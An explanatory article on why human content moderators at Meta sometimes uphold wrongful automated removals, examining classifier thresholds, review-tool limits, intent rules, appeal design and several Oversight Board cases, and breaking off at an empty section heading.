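# Content moderators upholding erroneous automated removals of posts

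## How a machine flag becomes a removal

On the largest social media platforms, software does most content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. People publish billions of posts a day on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals there happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post. Thousands of human moderators handle much of what the software cannot settle. Many are at-scale reviewers, usually employed by contractors, who work through a queue of posts under detailed written rules.

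Software is worst at judging posts whose meaning depends on context. A news report about a terrorist group may contain the same names and pictures as the group's propaganda, and counter-speech quotes or refers to hateful or violent language to condemn or resist it. Human reviewers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but in a number of documented cases a reviewer looked at a post that broke no rule and confirmed the software's assessment, and sometimes further reviewers did the same. Much of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds and that can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts.

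### Scores and thresholds

First, a machine-learning model called a classifier scores how likely a post is to break a given rule, such as the ban on hate speech or on graphic violence. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a review team.

What happens to a flagged post depends largely on its score. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) says that the software may remove a post at once if the score indicates a nearly certain violation. If the score indicates less certainty, the post joins a queue for people to review.

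Suppose a platform removes every post that scores 0.95 or more, sends those from 0.60 up to 0.95 to reviewers, and leaves the rest alone. Suppose also that the scores are accurate on average, so 97 of every 100 posts scoring 0.97 break the rule. Removing 1,000 of those posts without review would take down 30 harmless ones and save reviewers 1,000 decisions. Removing 1,000 posts scoring 0.70 would take down 300 harmless ones, so the platform has much more reason to pay for human review there. The upper threshold therefore reflects how many wrong removals the platform will accept in return for speed and reviewers' time. Lowering it would remove more harmful posts immediately, but also more harmless ones.

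Because reviewers get the doubtful posts, their queue contains a higher proportion of wrong flags, meaning machine flags on posts that break no rule. In the example, a reviewer who always agreed with the software would be wrong on 5 to 40 percent of posts, depending on the score, while the software acting alone above 0.95 would be wrong on at most 5 percent. Human review is therefore worth having only if the reviewer considers something the score doesn't capture.

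Meta ranks posts for review by the severity of the possible harm, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate its rules, rather than by order of arrival. It introduced this ranking partly because reviewers had been spending most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly harmless. Reviewers each get their own queue, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Posts that require knowledge of a particular subject or language go to teams that have it, and reviewers can escalate hard cases to specialists inside the company.

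Meta then uses reviewers' decisions to train the software. If a reviewer upholds a wrong flag, the post can enter the training data as an example of a violation. The Oversight Board warned more generally in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that automation amplifies human error through biases in the training data.

### Who made the mistake

The author of a removed post can usually appeal, which means asking Meta to look again. Counting the appeal, a harmless post can disappear in four ways:

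- Software removes the post, and no person ever reviews it.
- Software removes the post, the author appeals, and a person upholds the removal.
- Software flags the post, and a person decides to remove it.
- Another user reports the post, and a person decides to remove it.

In most of the documented cases, software flagged the post and a person removed it. These cases are useful for studying deference, which here means upholding a decision because the machine or an earlier reviewer made it, rather than because of one's own reading of the post. A person who upholds an automated removal on appeal may defer in the same way. A removal that began with a user's report can be just as wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about how people treat software, because the first reviewer had no machine flag to defer to. The later sections therefore list what triggered each removal.

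These categories overlap in practice, because Meta also lets software decide some user reports without a human reviewer.

### Two errors with no reviewer in them

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture to Instagram with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. The company's rules expressly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness, but Instagram removed the post. The Oversight Board found that the detection and removal were entirely automated. The software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese on the image.

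The Oversight Board asked Meta to let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human. Meta assessed whether this was feasible and declined, as the Board noted in a later decision on a similar post. Meta did improve the software's ability to read text on images. According to the Board, over 30 days in February and March 2023 the improvements helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. This is a gain, but the figure includes posts that the reviewers may then have removed.

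In the second case, violent images flooded Meta's platforms after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began its military campaign in Gaza. Meta responded by lowering the threshold score at which its classifier for graphic violence removed posts from Israel and Gaza. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, from December 2023, this meant Meta would miss fewer violations while its reviewers were stretched, but would wrongly remove more posts. Meta also used matching banks, stores of known violating images and videos, to remove copies automatically. To reduce the effect of errors, it withheld the usual penalties against accounts for those removals.

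In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and a caption in Arabic and English condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video under its rules on graphic content. The user appealed, and software rejected the appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. No human reviewed either decision, according to the Oversight Board. An appeal of this kind offers little protection, because a second check of classifier scores will probably repeat any mistake made in the first.

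The video was removed for showing internal organs, but after the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta said it could not conclusively determine whether it did. Meta added that even if organs were visible, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness. The Board also found a problem in the system's design. The software did not appear able to apply a warning screen to a graphic video because its caption condemned what it showed, and it was unclear whether the software could pass such a video to a person.

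The software alone made the errors in both cases, so the cases support having human review but are not evidence that reviewers defer to machines.

### How the Oversight Board picks its cases

Before appealing to the Oversight Board, a user must obtain a final decision from Meta and still have an active account, according to the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Meta then issues a reference number, which the user submits with the case. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult, according to its *Further asked questions*.

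A committee of Oversight Board members selects the cases. In the standard timetable that the Board published in its early years, the public has two weeks to comment, a five-member panel reaches a binding decision, and the whole Board ratifies it, all within 90 days of Meta's final decision. Urgent cases go faster, and in the case of the Al-Shifa video, a five-member panel decided without a vote of the full Board.

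The Oversight Board takes only a small number of appeals and does not choose them at random. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) lists seven priorities, including automated enforcement, hate speech, and crises and armed conflicts. Under hate speech, the Board wants to ensure that enforcement does not penalize people who speak out against hate. Cases chosen this way will include a lot of counter-speech and war reporting, whatever their share of all removals. They can show in detail how a mistake happened and how many people missed it, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

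Meta examines a post again when the Board selects it, and often restores it soon afterwards, as it did in both of the cases above. On its own page about one case, *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta attributes the change to "additional review", which found that the removal was an error. The most likely explanation is that the new review is better. Staff preparing an answer to the Board can concentrate on one post, know the policy and have a reason to be careful, while an at-scale reviewer has a queue of posts to get through. Meta may also prefer to concede a case it expects to lose.

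In the breast cancer case, Meta argued that because it had restored the post, it no longer disagreed with the user and the Oversight Board had nothing to decide. The Board rejected this argument because the disagreement only had to exist when the user exhausted Meta's internal appeals, and because users were owed an explanation as well as their post. If the Board had accepted the argument, Meta could have closed any awkward case by restoring the content, and the public record would include far fewer moderation errors.

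### The division of work in 2026

In January 2025, Meta began concentrating its proactive searches on illegal content and severe violations and relying more on user reports for lesser ones, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). A larger change came in March 2026, when Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that the vendors include Accenture.

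According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and will move to "AI-first enforcement" only where the system has consistently done better than existing methods. In one early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. But the results Meta published in March cover scams, impersonation, account theft and solicitation, not news reporting or counter-speech, where a harmless post can use the same words as a forbidden one.

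In June, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta planned to give AI 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. A doubtful post that a model would once have sent to a person may therefore go to another model instead. Because fewer people will review flags, fewer will uphold wrong ones.

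Whether the new systems will remove fewer harmless posts is a separate question. Meta's tests found that they make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10 percent more violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram for the first half of the year. These averages can hide poor results in particular languages or on particular subjects. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. The employees also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. Meta rejected the criticism, cited its test results and pointed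 out that users can still appeal.

It is less clear who will hear those appeals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, drawing on the same Financial Times report, wrote in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) that human reviewers usually handle them. Meta promised in March that people would keep playing a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but made no such promise about individual posts that are removed. But in July, Constantin reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that users whose accounts were banned by mistake often found they could appeal only through more AI.

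## What the first reviewer sees and is told to decide

A reviewer can uphold a wrong flag without being careless. The review tool may hide the part of a post that makes it harmless, or Meta's written rules may forbid the conclusion an ordinary reader would draw. Reviewers also have to work fast, which makes both problems harder to overcome. Because a person who reads attentively and follows the rules can still agree with the software every time, agreement does not by itself show deference.

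### One image out of eight

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a political poem as a carousel, a single post of eight text images that readers swipe through in order. A few days earlier President Javier Milei had criticised "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech at the World Economic Forum, and a large protest march was about to take place in Buenos Aires. The poem attacked the government's policies and the apathy of people who thought those policies would not affect them.

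According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* decision, the second of the poem's eight images suggested that readers might feel unaffected because they were not gay, trans, a woman, a pensioner or a student. It referred to gay men and trans women with two words that Meta lists as slurs. A day later, although no user had reported the post, Meta's software flagged this image and sent it to an at-scale reviewer, who could not see the other seven. The reviewer decided that it broke the rules on hateful conduct. Meta removed the image, left the rest of the poem up and gave the user a strike, a mark that can lead to penalties as strikes accumulate. The user appealed the same day, and another reviewer upheld the removal.

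Meta allows slurs when a user condemns or reports on hateful speech, or uses the words about themselves or in an empowering way. The whole poem is allowed under this policy, because the author goes on to promise to protest on behalf of the people who stay at home. But a reviewer who read only the second image would see two listed slurs alongside mentions of women, pensioners and students. An alert reviewer might have suspected an innocent meaning from those mentions, but could not have confirmed it. The Oversight Board called it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use without the full carousel.

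When the Board selected the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images and restored the one that had been removed. This reversal is poor evidence that the at-scale reviewers deferred to the software, because they had seen only a fragment of what the experts read. The appeal added little because the second reviewer saw the same fragment as the first and was likely to make the same mistake.

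The poem's fourth image contained one of the same slurs, but it stayed up because no classifier flagged it and no reviewer saw it. Readers saw the poem with part of it missing. The Oversight Board pointed out that removing one image can distort what a user means, especially if readers cannot tell that anything is gone.

Instagram had offered carousels for more than eight years by then, so the problem was hardly due to the feature being new. The Board recommended that reviewers be able to see everything in a post, even when the software sends them only one image. Meta replied in *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025) that reviewers can judge many carousel images without seeing the rest of the post, and that showing more would lengthen reviews and could create backlogs. It was considering whether to give the extra context to all reviewers or only to certain teams. In its report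 to the Board on the second half of 2025, Meta said this assessment was still in its early stages.

Meta's worry about backlogs is reasonable, but how much reviewing slows down depends on how the tool works. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 seconds on an ordinary post and reviews for seven hours a day, for a total of 1,260 posts. If one post in ten is a carousel and reading each one in full takes a minute, the total falls to 1,050, a loss of 17 percent. If the reviewer opens the full carousel only when the flagged image is ambiguous, say one time in ten, the total falls to about 1,235, a loss of 2 percent. The Oversight Board had something like the second version in mind, since it wrote that reviewers should see the other images "when they deem it necessary". That approach would depend on reviewers noticing that an image is ambiguous, which is harder when its wording matches a list of slurs.

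Outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers see only part of a post. The Board asked Meta when reviewers have access to a full carousel, and Meta answered but refused to let the Board publish the information.

Carousels continued to cause errors. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, from April 2026, concerns a carousel of nine images about older lesbian couples that a Brazilian user posted in September 2025. Two of the images contained a slur that the user said she was reclaiming. Meta removed a different image, which contained no slur, and restored it after the Board raised the case. The Board did not report whether software or a person made the decision, so the case is evidence of trouble with carousels but only weak evidence about reviewers.

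### Exceptions that reviewers cannot grant

A reviewer who sees the full post may still lack the authority to leave it up. Two July 2024 posts about the Himba people of Namibia illustrate this. One was a photograph of two bare-breasted women in traditional dress. According to the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, from June 2025, a nudity classifier removed it from Instagram, the user appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the removal.

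The other post was a short video of a Himba man dancing, with bare-chested women in the background. The same kind of classifier flagged it for human review, but it ranked too low in the queue for anyone to look at it. When its views or interactions increased, the classifier flagged it again and a reviewer removed it. Another human review confirmed the removal on appeal.

Missing context played some part here too. The photograph was part of a carousel, and the Oversight Board noted in its later decision on the Argentine poem that the reviewers had access to only one image. Other pictures showed the women with the person who posted them, which the Board took as a further sign that the women had consented.

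But seeing those pictures would not have changed what an at-scale reviewer could do. Meta prohibited images of uncovered female nipples, with exceptions for things such as breastfeeding, protest and medical information, but not for Indigenous custom. Both posts broke the rule as written, so on a strict definition the flags were correct and the reviewers who upheld them applied the rule properly.

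The Oversight Board thought Meta was wrong to refuse a "spirit of the policy" allowance. Meta uses this allowance to leave up a post that breaks the letter of a rule when removing it would defeat the rule's purpose. Its confidential guidelines cover nudity that is a socially accepted part of a group's customs. Meta did not think the Himba women had shown that they consented to the images being shared, but the Board found enough signs of consent under Meta's guidelines.

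Only Meta's policy teams can grant such an allowance. Meta does not tell at-scale reviewers to look for posts that might qualify, or let them pass such posts on. Even a reviewer with expert knowledge of Himba customs would have had to remove the photograph.

The same decision covers pictures from two better-connected accounts: a Brazilian political party's picture of Yanomami women and a German newspaper's picture of a woman from the Karo people of Ethiopia. Reviewers judged that both broke the nudity rule, but both ended up staying online with special allowances. Both accounts belonged to cross-check, a programme that gives some users' posts extra review, and this gave them access to people who could make an exception. The party also appealed through a personal contact at Meta. A majority of the Board thought Meta should have removed the Karo picture, because the newspaper had used it to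 illustrate an article about Mayan parenting.

The Oversight Board suggested giving at-scale reviewers objective cues, such as hashtags or cultural symbols, for escalating these posts. Reviewers could then escalate a post instead of having to confirm or overrule the software. As long as they must choose between removing a post and ignoring the written rule, their decisions are very weak evidence of how much they trust a machine flag.

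### Meta's rule on intent

Rules against hate speech are harder to apply, because whether a sentence attacks people or defends them can depend on what its author means. The Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023) concerns two Instagram posts by a user in Sweden. One contained a recording of a woman describing her violent relationship. In the caption, the user wrote that "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically – all the time, every day", but also gave a helpline number, listed support organisations and mentioned the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women.

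A Meta classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech against men. Because of a bug, it created two review jobs, and two reviewers each judged the post twice, finding a violation every time. The user appealed, and one of the same reviewers upheld the removal. About an hour after the post first appeared, a system that looks for wrongful removals sent it back to both reviewers, and both confirmed their decision. The same two people had now done all seven reviews. The Board recommended that Meta send later reviews to someone new.

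The difficulty lay in the reviewers' instructions; nothing in the Board's account suggests that the review tool hid any part of this post. Meta prohibited statements that described a protected group, including men, as violent or sexual criminals, unless the statement was "qualified", meaning that it used statistics, referred to individuals or described direct experience. An unqualified statement explicitly attributed the behaviour to all or most of the group. Reviewers were to remove a statement if the user had not made clear which kind it was.

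Under that default, a reviewer can uphold a wrong flag by following instructions. Meta said that the sentence about men was unqualified when read in isolation. According to Meta's *First Bundled Case About Violence Against Women*, subject matter experts later found it qualified, and the company restored the post. They relied on the helpline, the international day and the woman's account of her experience. Meta also cited the user's "clear intent to raise awareness", although it told the Oversight Board that its policies generally give at-scale reviewers no discretion to consider intent.

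The Board asked what guidance would have led the reviewers to the right answer. Meta pointed to confidential instructions, but these focused on matters that did not arise in the case. The company said it would still expect its reviewers to recognise the post as harmless. They probably could not have done so reliably, because Meta's experts reached that conclusion using cues missing from the reviewers' instructions.

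Meta's reason for the restriction is consistency. It told the Board that "divining intent for hate speech invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". This is a serious argument. If thousands of reviewers each guess what a user meant, one may leave up a sentence that another removes, and reviewers may be more lenient with people they agree with. Users who want to spread hatred could also pass it off as irony.

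The Swedish user's other post lends some support to Meta's argument. In this video, a woman called herself a man-hater but said that she did not hate all men and that the term meant condemning violence against women. She compared the fear of men to the fear of snakes, most of which are harmless. The case began with user reports, not a machine flag. Meta removed the video, upheld the removal after human review and kept to its position when the Board took the case. A majority of the Oversight Board decided to restore the video, but some members thought that it broke the rules, and some thought the same of the post with the helpline. If people who have weeks to study a post disagree about its meaning, reviewers with far less time will disagree too. A reviewer who upholds a removal that the Board later overturns may therefore have made a considered judgment.

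Meta put the rule slightly differently in the case of the Argentine poem. In January 2025 it had clarified that the exceptions for slurs applied only when the user's intent was clear, so the Oversight Board asked how this fitted with telling reviewers not to infer intent. Meta saw no conflict, saying that reviewers do not have to infer what a speaker intends but may consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the content", for example when a user writes that they denounce the use of a particular slur.

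The Board was not convinced that this gives reviewers enough authority. People seldom state their purpose so plainly. The poem's purpose was clear, but the author expressed it through artistic language and references to Argentine politics. The Board had held in earlier cases, including Wampum Belt, that a user need not state an intention outright if the whole post makes it clear. Since Meta employs people to review posts, the Board wanted it to rely on their ability to interpret what they read.

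Meta and the Board disagree less than it may appear, since both accept that a reviewer may use evidence inside the post. They differ over how much a reviewer may conclude from several pieces of evidence when the user hasn't stated the conclusion. For a post like the one about domestic violence, Meta could remove much of the difficulty by listing acceptable cues. A helpline number, for example, is as visible as the words "I condemn", and two reviewers are unlikely to disagree about whether a post contains one.

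The poem is a harder case, because no list of cues will cover verse or irony. Meta would have to let reviewers interpret such posts, which would lead to some inconsistency, or send them to specialists, which would cause some delay. The present rule also has drawbacks, mainly for some common forms of counter-speech. A user who condemns a slur in a plain statement has a good chance of protection, but someone who mocks the slur, reclaims it or puts it in a poem has much less.

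### Time and accuracy scores

Looking for cues takes time, and in 2023 the Oversight Board expressed concern that at-scale reviewers often have "mere seconds" to assess posts that may require complex judgments. The Board gave no average review time or daily quota, but the history of the domestic violence post gives some idea of the pace. Two people made five decisions on it in roughly its first hour online, presumably while reviewing many other posts.

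Meta's employees say its moderation teams have shrunk since then, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports a similar shift. The remaining reviewers don't necessarily have less time per post, because AI systems now do much of the work that people used to do. But if AI handles the easy posts, the ones that reach people will be harder on average, and a time limit designed for the old mixture will be too short.

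Removing harmless posts from review queues may also change what reviewers expect to see. Meta has publicly acknowledged using large language models to take out some posts that probably break no rule, as the Oversight Board noted in the poem decision. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 flagged posts, 300 of them harmless, a reviewer who always agrees with the flag is right 70 percent of the time. If a language model first clears 200 of the harmless posts, 100 of the remaining 800 are harmless, and the same reviewer is right 87.5 percent of the time. The model has spared 200 posts possible removal, but the 100 harmless posts it failed to clear now go to a reviewer who has more reason than before to expect a violation.

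Whether such a habit gets a reviewer into trouble depends on how the company measures accuracy. Meta audits the accuracy of human review internally. In September 2024 the Oversight Board asked it to publish the results for hate speech in a form that could be compared across languages or regions. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it had launched the first version of a new system for measuring "enforcement precision and reviewer effectiveness" and would share data as the system matured. When the Board decided the Brazilian carousel case in April 2026, it was still waiting for the data.

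A common way to score reviewers is to have an auditor decide a sample of posts again and count how often the two agree. This method treats the auditor's answer as correct. It works well if the auditor knows more than the reviewer, but much less well if both have the same partial view of the post and the same restrictive instructions.

Take 100 flagged posts that contain a listed slur and no explicit condemnation. Suppose that 60 of them turn out to be harmless when someone reads them in full. An auditor who sees only the flagged part and removes doubtful posts by default might leave up 10 of the harmless posts and remove the other 90 posts. Two imaginary reviewers would then score as follows:

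| Reviewer | Agreement with the auditor | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removes all 100 posts | 90 of 100 | 60 |
| Correctly recognises all 60 harmless posts | 50 of 100 | 0 |

The better reviewer gets a far worse score. If pay or continued employment depends on that score, a sensible reviewer will decide based on what the auditor will think rather than whether the post is harmless. This differs from deference to the software, because the reviewer is anticipating a later check and may not trust the software at all. The posts are removed either way, and the two motives look identical in the company's data.

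The reviews of the domestic violence post show that reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. All seven decisions were the same, and Meta later accepted that all seven were wrong. A fairer test would have policy experts check a sample of decisions, with access to the full post and freedom to consider context. In the example above, experts who judged every post correctly would agree with the careful reviewer 100 times and with the one who removes everything only 40 times. Expert time is expensive, but a sample would be enough to reveal a gap of that size.

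### Decisions without recorded reasons

These explanations would be easier to separate if reviewers noted why they upheld a flag, but at-scale reviewers generally record only the decision. When the Oversight Board examined the domestic violence post, which had been through seven reviews, Meta had to reconstruct the reason for the removal from the post itself and could say only that the sentence about men had "likely" caused it.

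The reviewer of the Argentine poem might have upheld the removal because the image contained listed slurs and no visible condemnation, which would point to the hidden images and the rule on intent. The reviewer might instead have believed that the author was insulting gay and trans people, which would suggest a problem with training or knowledge of local usage. Or the reviewer might have glanced at the highlighted image and assumed that the software was right, which is the only one of the three that is deference. All three leave the same entry in the records, so Meta could spend money on training when it needed to fix the review tool.

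The loss also affects the software, which learns from reviewers' decisions. If the reviewer had been able to note that part of the post was missing, Meta could have kept the example out of the training data. Whoever hears an appeal would benefit too, because they could check a colleague's statement that a post contains no condemnation, whereas a bare decision to remove the post gives them no specific reason to check.

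Reviewers could not practically write an explanation for every post when reviews last seconds. Meta could ask for reasons on a random sample, or let reviewers pick from a short menu that includes "not enough context to decide". Meta would have to treat these reasons with some caution, since a reviewer who simply trusted the flag could easily pick a respectable one afterwards. They would be most reliable about missing context, because Meta could check them against what the tool displayed.

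## Appeals that repeated the first reviewer's mistake

An appeal relies on a second reviewer to notice what the first one missed, so it works badly when something about the post or the instructions misleads them both. In the case of the Swedish post about domestic violence, the Oversight Board recommended sending repeat reviews to someone new. That would stop reviewers from checking their own decisions, but an earlier case shows that a new reviewer can easily repeat the mistake.

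### An artwork with a hateful title

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt on Facebook. Artists weave shells into these belts to form images that record stories and agreements. This belt told the story of Kamloops in British Columbia, where a First Nation had announced in May that it had found unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children. The artist had titled it "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first US federal Indian boarding school. The post explained the belt's images, apologised for any pain they might cause survivors and said that the artist's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

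According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, nobody reported the post. One classifier analysed its content and gave a low-confidence prediction of hate speech, and another used contextual signals to predict that many people might see and share it. Meta's system sent the post for human review because hate speech does more harm when it spreads widely. A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region removed the post the day after it went up, when it had more than 4,000 views. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region also judged it to be hate speech.

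Meta restored the post on 27 August, after the Board selected the case, and called the removal an "enforcement error". It did not tell the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see the message.

This machine flag was weak evidence of a violation. The post reached a human reviewer partly because of its likely audience, which has no bearing on whether it broke a rule. A reviewer who assumed that flagged posts are probably hateful would have given the flag too much weight.

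The problems that affected the Argentine poem do not explain the error either. The artist's post was a single picture with a text that stated its purpose outright. Meta told the Board that a reviewer did not need to know the history of residential schools to get the answer right, because the stated purpose was enough. The Board said the purpose would have been clear even without the statement. It thought the quotation marks around the title should have made a reviewer look more closely.

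Meta could not explain why two people had missed all this. Its moderators do not record their reasons, so the Board could only suggest possible causes. Reviewers may have had too little time or training. Those in the Asia-Pacific region may have known little about the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America. The Board also found the internal guidance limited. Under it, reviewers were to lean towards removing hateful language when the user's intent was unclear, and even a clear statement of intent would not always prevent removal. As far as the Board knew, the guidance did not explain how to judge intent in a work of art that quotes hate speech.

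The second reviewer probably did not defer to the first, because at the time Meta did not tell appeal reviewers that the user had contested an earlier decision, or what that decision was. Either reviewer could still have deferred to the machine flag. But they also saw the same violent phrase and had the same guidance, which could have led both to the same mistake even with the first decision hidden.

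### How counter-speech misleads people and software

Software and successive reviewers are especially likely to make the same mistake with counter-speech, because the post contains words that would break a rule on their own. "Kill the Indian", read alone, is a call for violence against an ethnic group. The software and each reviewer detect the phrase, but the context that makes it harmless can be anywhere else in the post and take almost any form, such as an explanation, a pair of quotation marks or a change of voice.

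The instruction to remove hateful language when the intent is unclear adds to the problem. It applied to both the first reviewer and the appeal reviewer, so if both were unsure of a post's intent, both would decide to remove it.

The Oversight Board wrote in its 2024 paper on automation that people often complain to it about this kind of removal. They describe posts that condemned, mocked or drew attention to hate speech, but that software, and sometimes reviewers, mistook for hate speech itself. These complaints show that the problem is familiar, but not how common it is. In its Wampum Belt decision, the Board made the related point that a system can perform well overall and still do badly on a small category of posts where mistakes matter a great deal.

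### Three posts containing the word "kill"

A similar failure occurred under a different rule in March 2023, when three people in the United States posted about abortion and each attributed violent words to an opponent. The first post, headed "Pro-Abortion Logic", appeared in a Facebook group opposed to abortion. Its imagined speaker wanted to spare a child from poverty, hunger and rejection, and concluded, "So we'll just kill you instead."

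The other two posts criticised a South Carolina bill that would have made people who have abortions eligible for the death penalty. An Instagram user shared a news headline about the bill and described its sponsors as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion". A Facebook user linked to an article and asked whether the lawmakers' position was that "it's wrong to kill so we are going to kill you".

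The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) describes what happened next. A classifier for hostile speech flagged all three posts with low confidence and sent them to reviewers, who removed them as death threats. All three users appealed. The reviews went as follows:

| Post | First review | Appeal, first reviewer | Appeal, second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook group | Threat | Threat | No review |
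| Instagram headline | Threat | Threat | No review |
| Facebook news article | Threat | No threat | Threat |

After the Board selected the cases, Meta accepted that six of the seven reviews were wrong. Four of the reviewers worked in the Asia Pacific region, three in Central and South Asia, and none in the United States.

Meta investigated each removal and concluded that it was "the result of human review error", meaning that a reviewer had decided wrongly "despite correct protocols in place". That description would fit a reviewer who was tired, missed the sarcasm or trusted the flag. Meta told the Board that it had no further information about why the six reviewers went wrong. Without that information, it is hard to see how Meta could be so sure that the protocols had played no part.

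The Board considered three explanations. The errors might be among the few, perhaps unavoidable, mistakes Meta makes in moderating hundreds of millions of posts each month, as Meta's answers implied. The reviewers might have misunderstood American language or politics because they came from elsewhere. Or Meta's guidance might have been inadequate, since it included nothing specific on abortion under the rules on violence and incitement.

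Some errors are unavoidable, but the Board found none of these posts ambiguous and said that well-trained moderators with the right language skills and clear guidance should not often get such posts wrong. The reviewers' location is a plausible explanation, because a reader has to recognise that the speaker is imitating someone else, and it helps to know who is arguing with whom. But the one reviewer who got it right also worked outside the United States, so it was possible to reach the correct answer from a distance.

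The case for better guidance is harder to assess. Meta had already written in its public policy that people often use threatening language in ways that are not serious, and reviewers could have applied that without a special instruction on abortion. But Meta told the Board that separating literal from non-literal threats is particularly challenging. The difficulties it listed included sarcasm, regional usage and the adoption of a third party's voice, and all three posts adopted a third party's voice.

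In a joint comment on the cases, two American civil liberties organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and ACLU (2023), suggested that moderators may lean towards agreeing with the classifier when they find a post ambiguous, a possibility missing from the Board's list. They asked Meta to record how moderators understood a post, so that it could tell whether to improve the classifier and train moderators to judge for themselves, or to rewrite a policy that moderators had misapplied.

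The organisations offered this explanation as a possibility, but a misreading of sarcasm would explain the decisions at least as well. The dissent on the Facebook news article shows that not every reviewer followed the flag. The dissenting reviewer's decision favoured the user, but the post stayed down.

### Two reviews to restore a post

Meta told the Board that it generally requires two reviews to overturn an initial enforcement decision. The first appeal reviewer found no threat in the Facebook news article, so the post went to another reviewer, who saw a threat, and Meta upheld the removal. If the first appeal reviewer had agreed with the removal, the appeal would have ended there, as it did for the other two posts.

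If each appeal reviewer independently recognises a wrongful removal 80 percent of the time, a single review would restore 80 of 100 harmless posts on appeal. If two reviewers must agree, the first clears 80 posts and the second clears 80 percent of those, so Meta restores 64 and the number that stay down rises from 20 to 36. In 16 of those 36 cases, the first appeal reviewer had correctly cleared the post.

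Meta presumably has the rule to prevent careless restorations, which it does well. Suppose users also appeal 900 correct removals, and each reviewer mistakenly clears 10 percent of the violating posts they see. A single review would put 90 violating posts back online, while requiring two reviewers to agree would put back only nine. Leaving 16 more harmless posts down to keep 81 more violating ones off the platform may be a good tradeoff if the violating posts contain real death threats. It is a much worse one if the violations are minor, or if a large share of the appealed removals are wrong.

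When a person made the original decision, the rule amounts to a majority vote of three reviewers, because the post is restored only if both appeal reviewers disagree with the first. If Meta applies the same rule to automated removals, the software's decision in effect counts as one of the three votes, and the post stays down if the two human reviewers disagree with each other.

The rule also makes the count of six wrong reviews less surprising. A removal upheld after a completed appeal normally involves two decisions against the post, one at the start and one on appeal. The Board hears only from users whose appeals failed, so three wrongful removals of this kind will contain six wrong decisions even if Meta's reviewers are excellent. Only the number of correct reviews could vary, from none to three, and here there was one.

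The figure of 64 percent assumes that one reviewer's mistake tells us nothing about whether the next will make it too. Counter-speech probably breaks that assumption. Imagine that 80 of the 100 harmless posts are straightforward and reviewers recognise them 95 percent of the time, while the other 20 are counter-speech and reviewers recognise them only 20 percent of the time. The average is still 80 percent, but the results are very uneven:

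| Harmless posts on appeal | Number | Restored by one review | Restored if two must agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straightforward posts | 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Counter-speech | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 73 |

The second review removed most of the small chance that counter-speech had, but an executive looking at the total might think the rule does little harm, because the overall result is better than 64. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever reviewers find one category much harder than the rest.

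Meta could keep the protection against careless restorations and leave fewer harmless posts removed by consulting someone better informed when reviewers disagree. In the first example, with 80 percent accuracy throughout, the two appeal reviewers would disagree on 16 of the 100 harmless posts. If a specialist judged all 16 correctly, Meta would restore 80 posts instead of 64. Specialists would also have to review the violating posts on which reviewers disagreed, so the added work would depend on how often that happened.

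### A second review that failed to load

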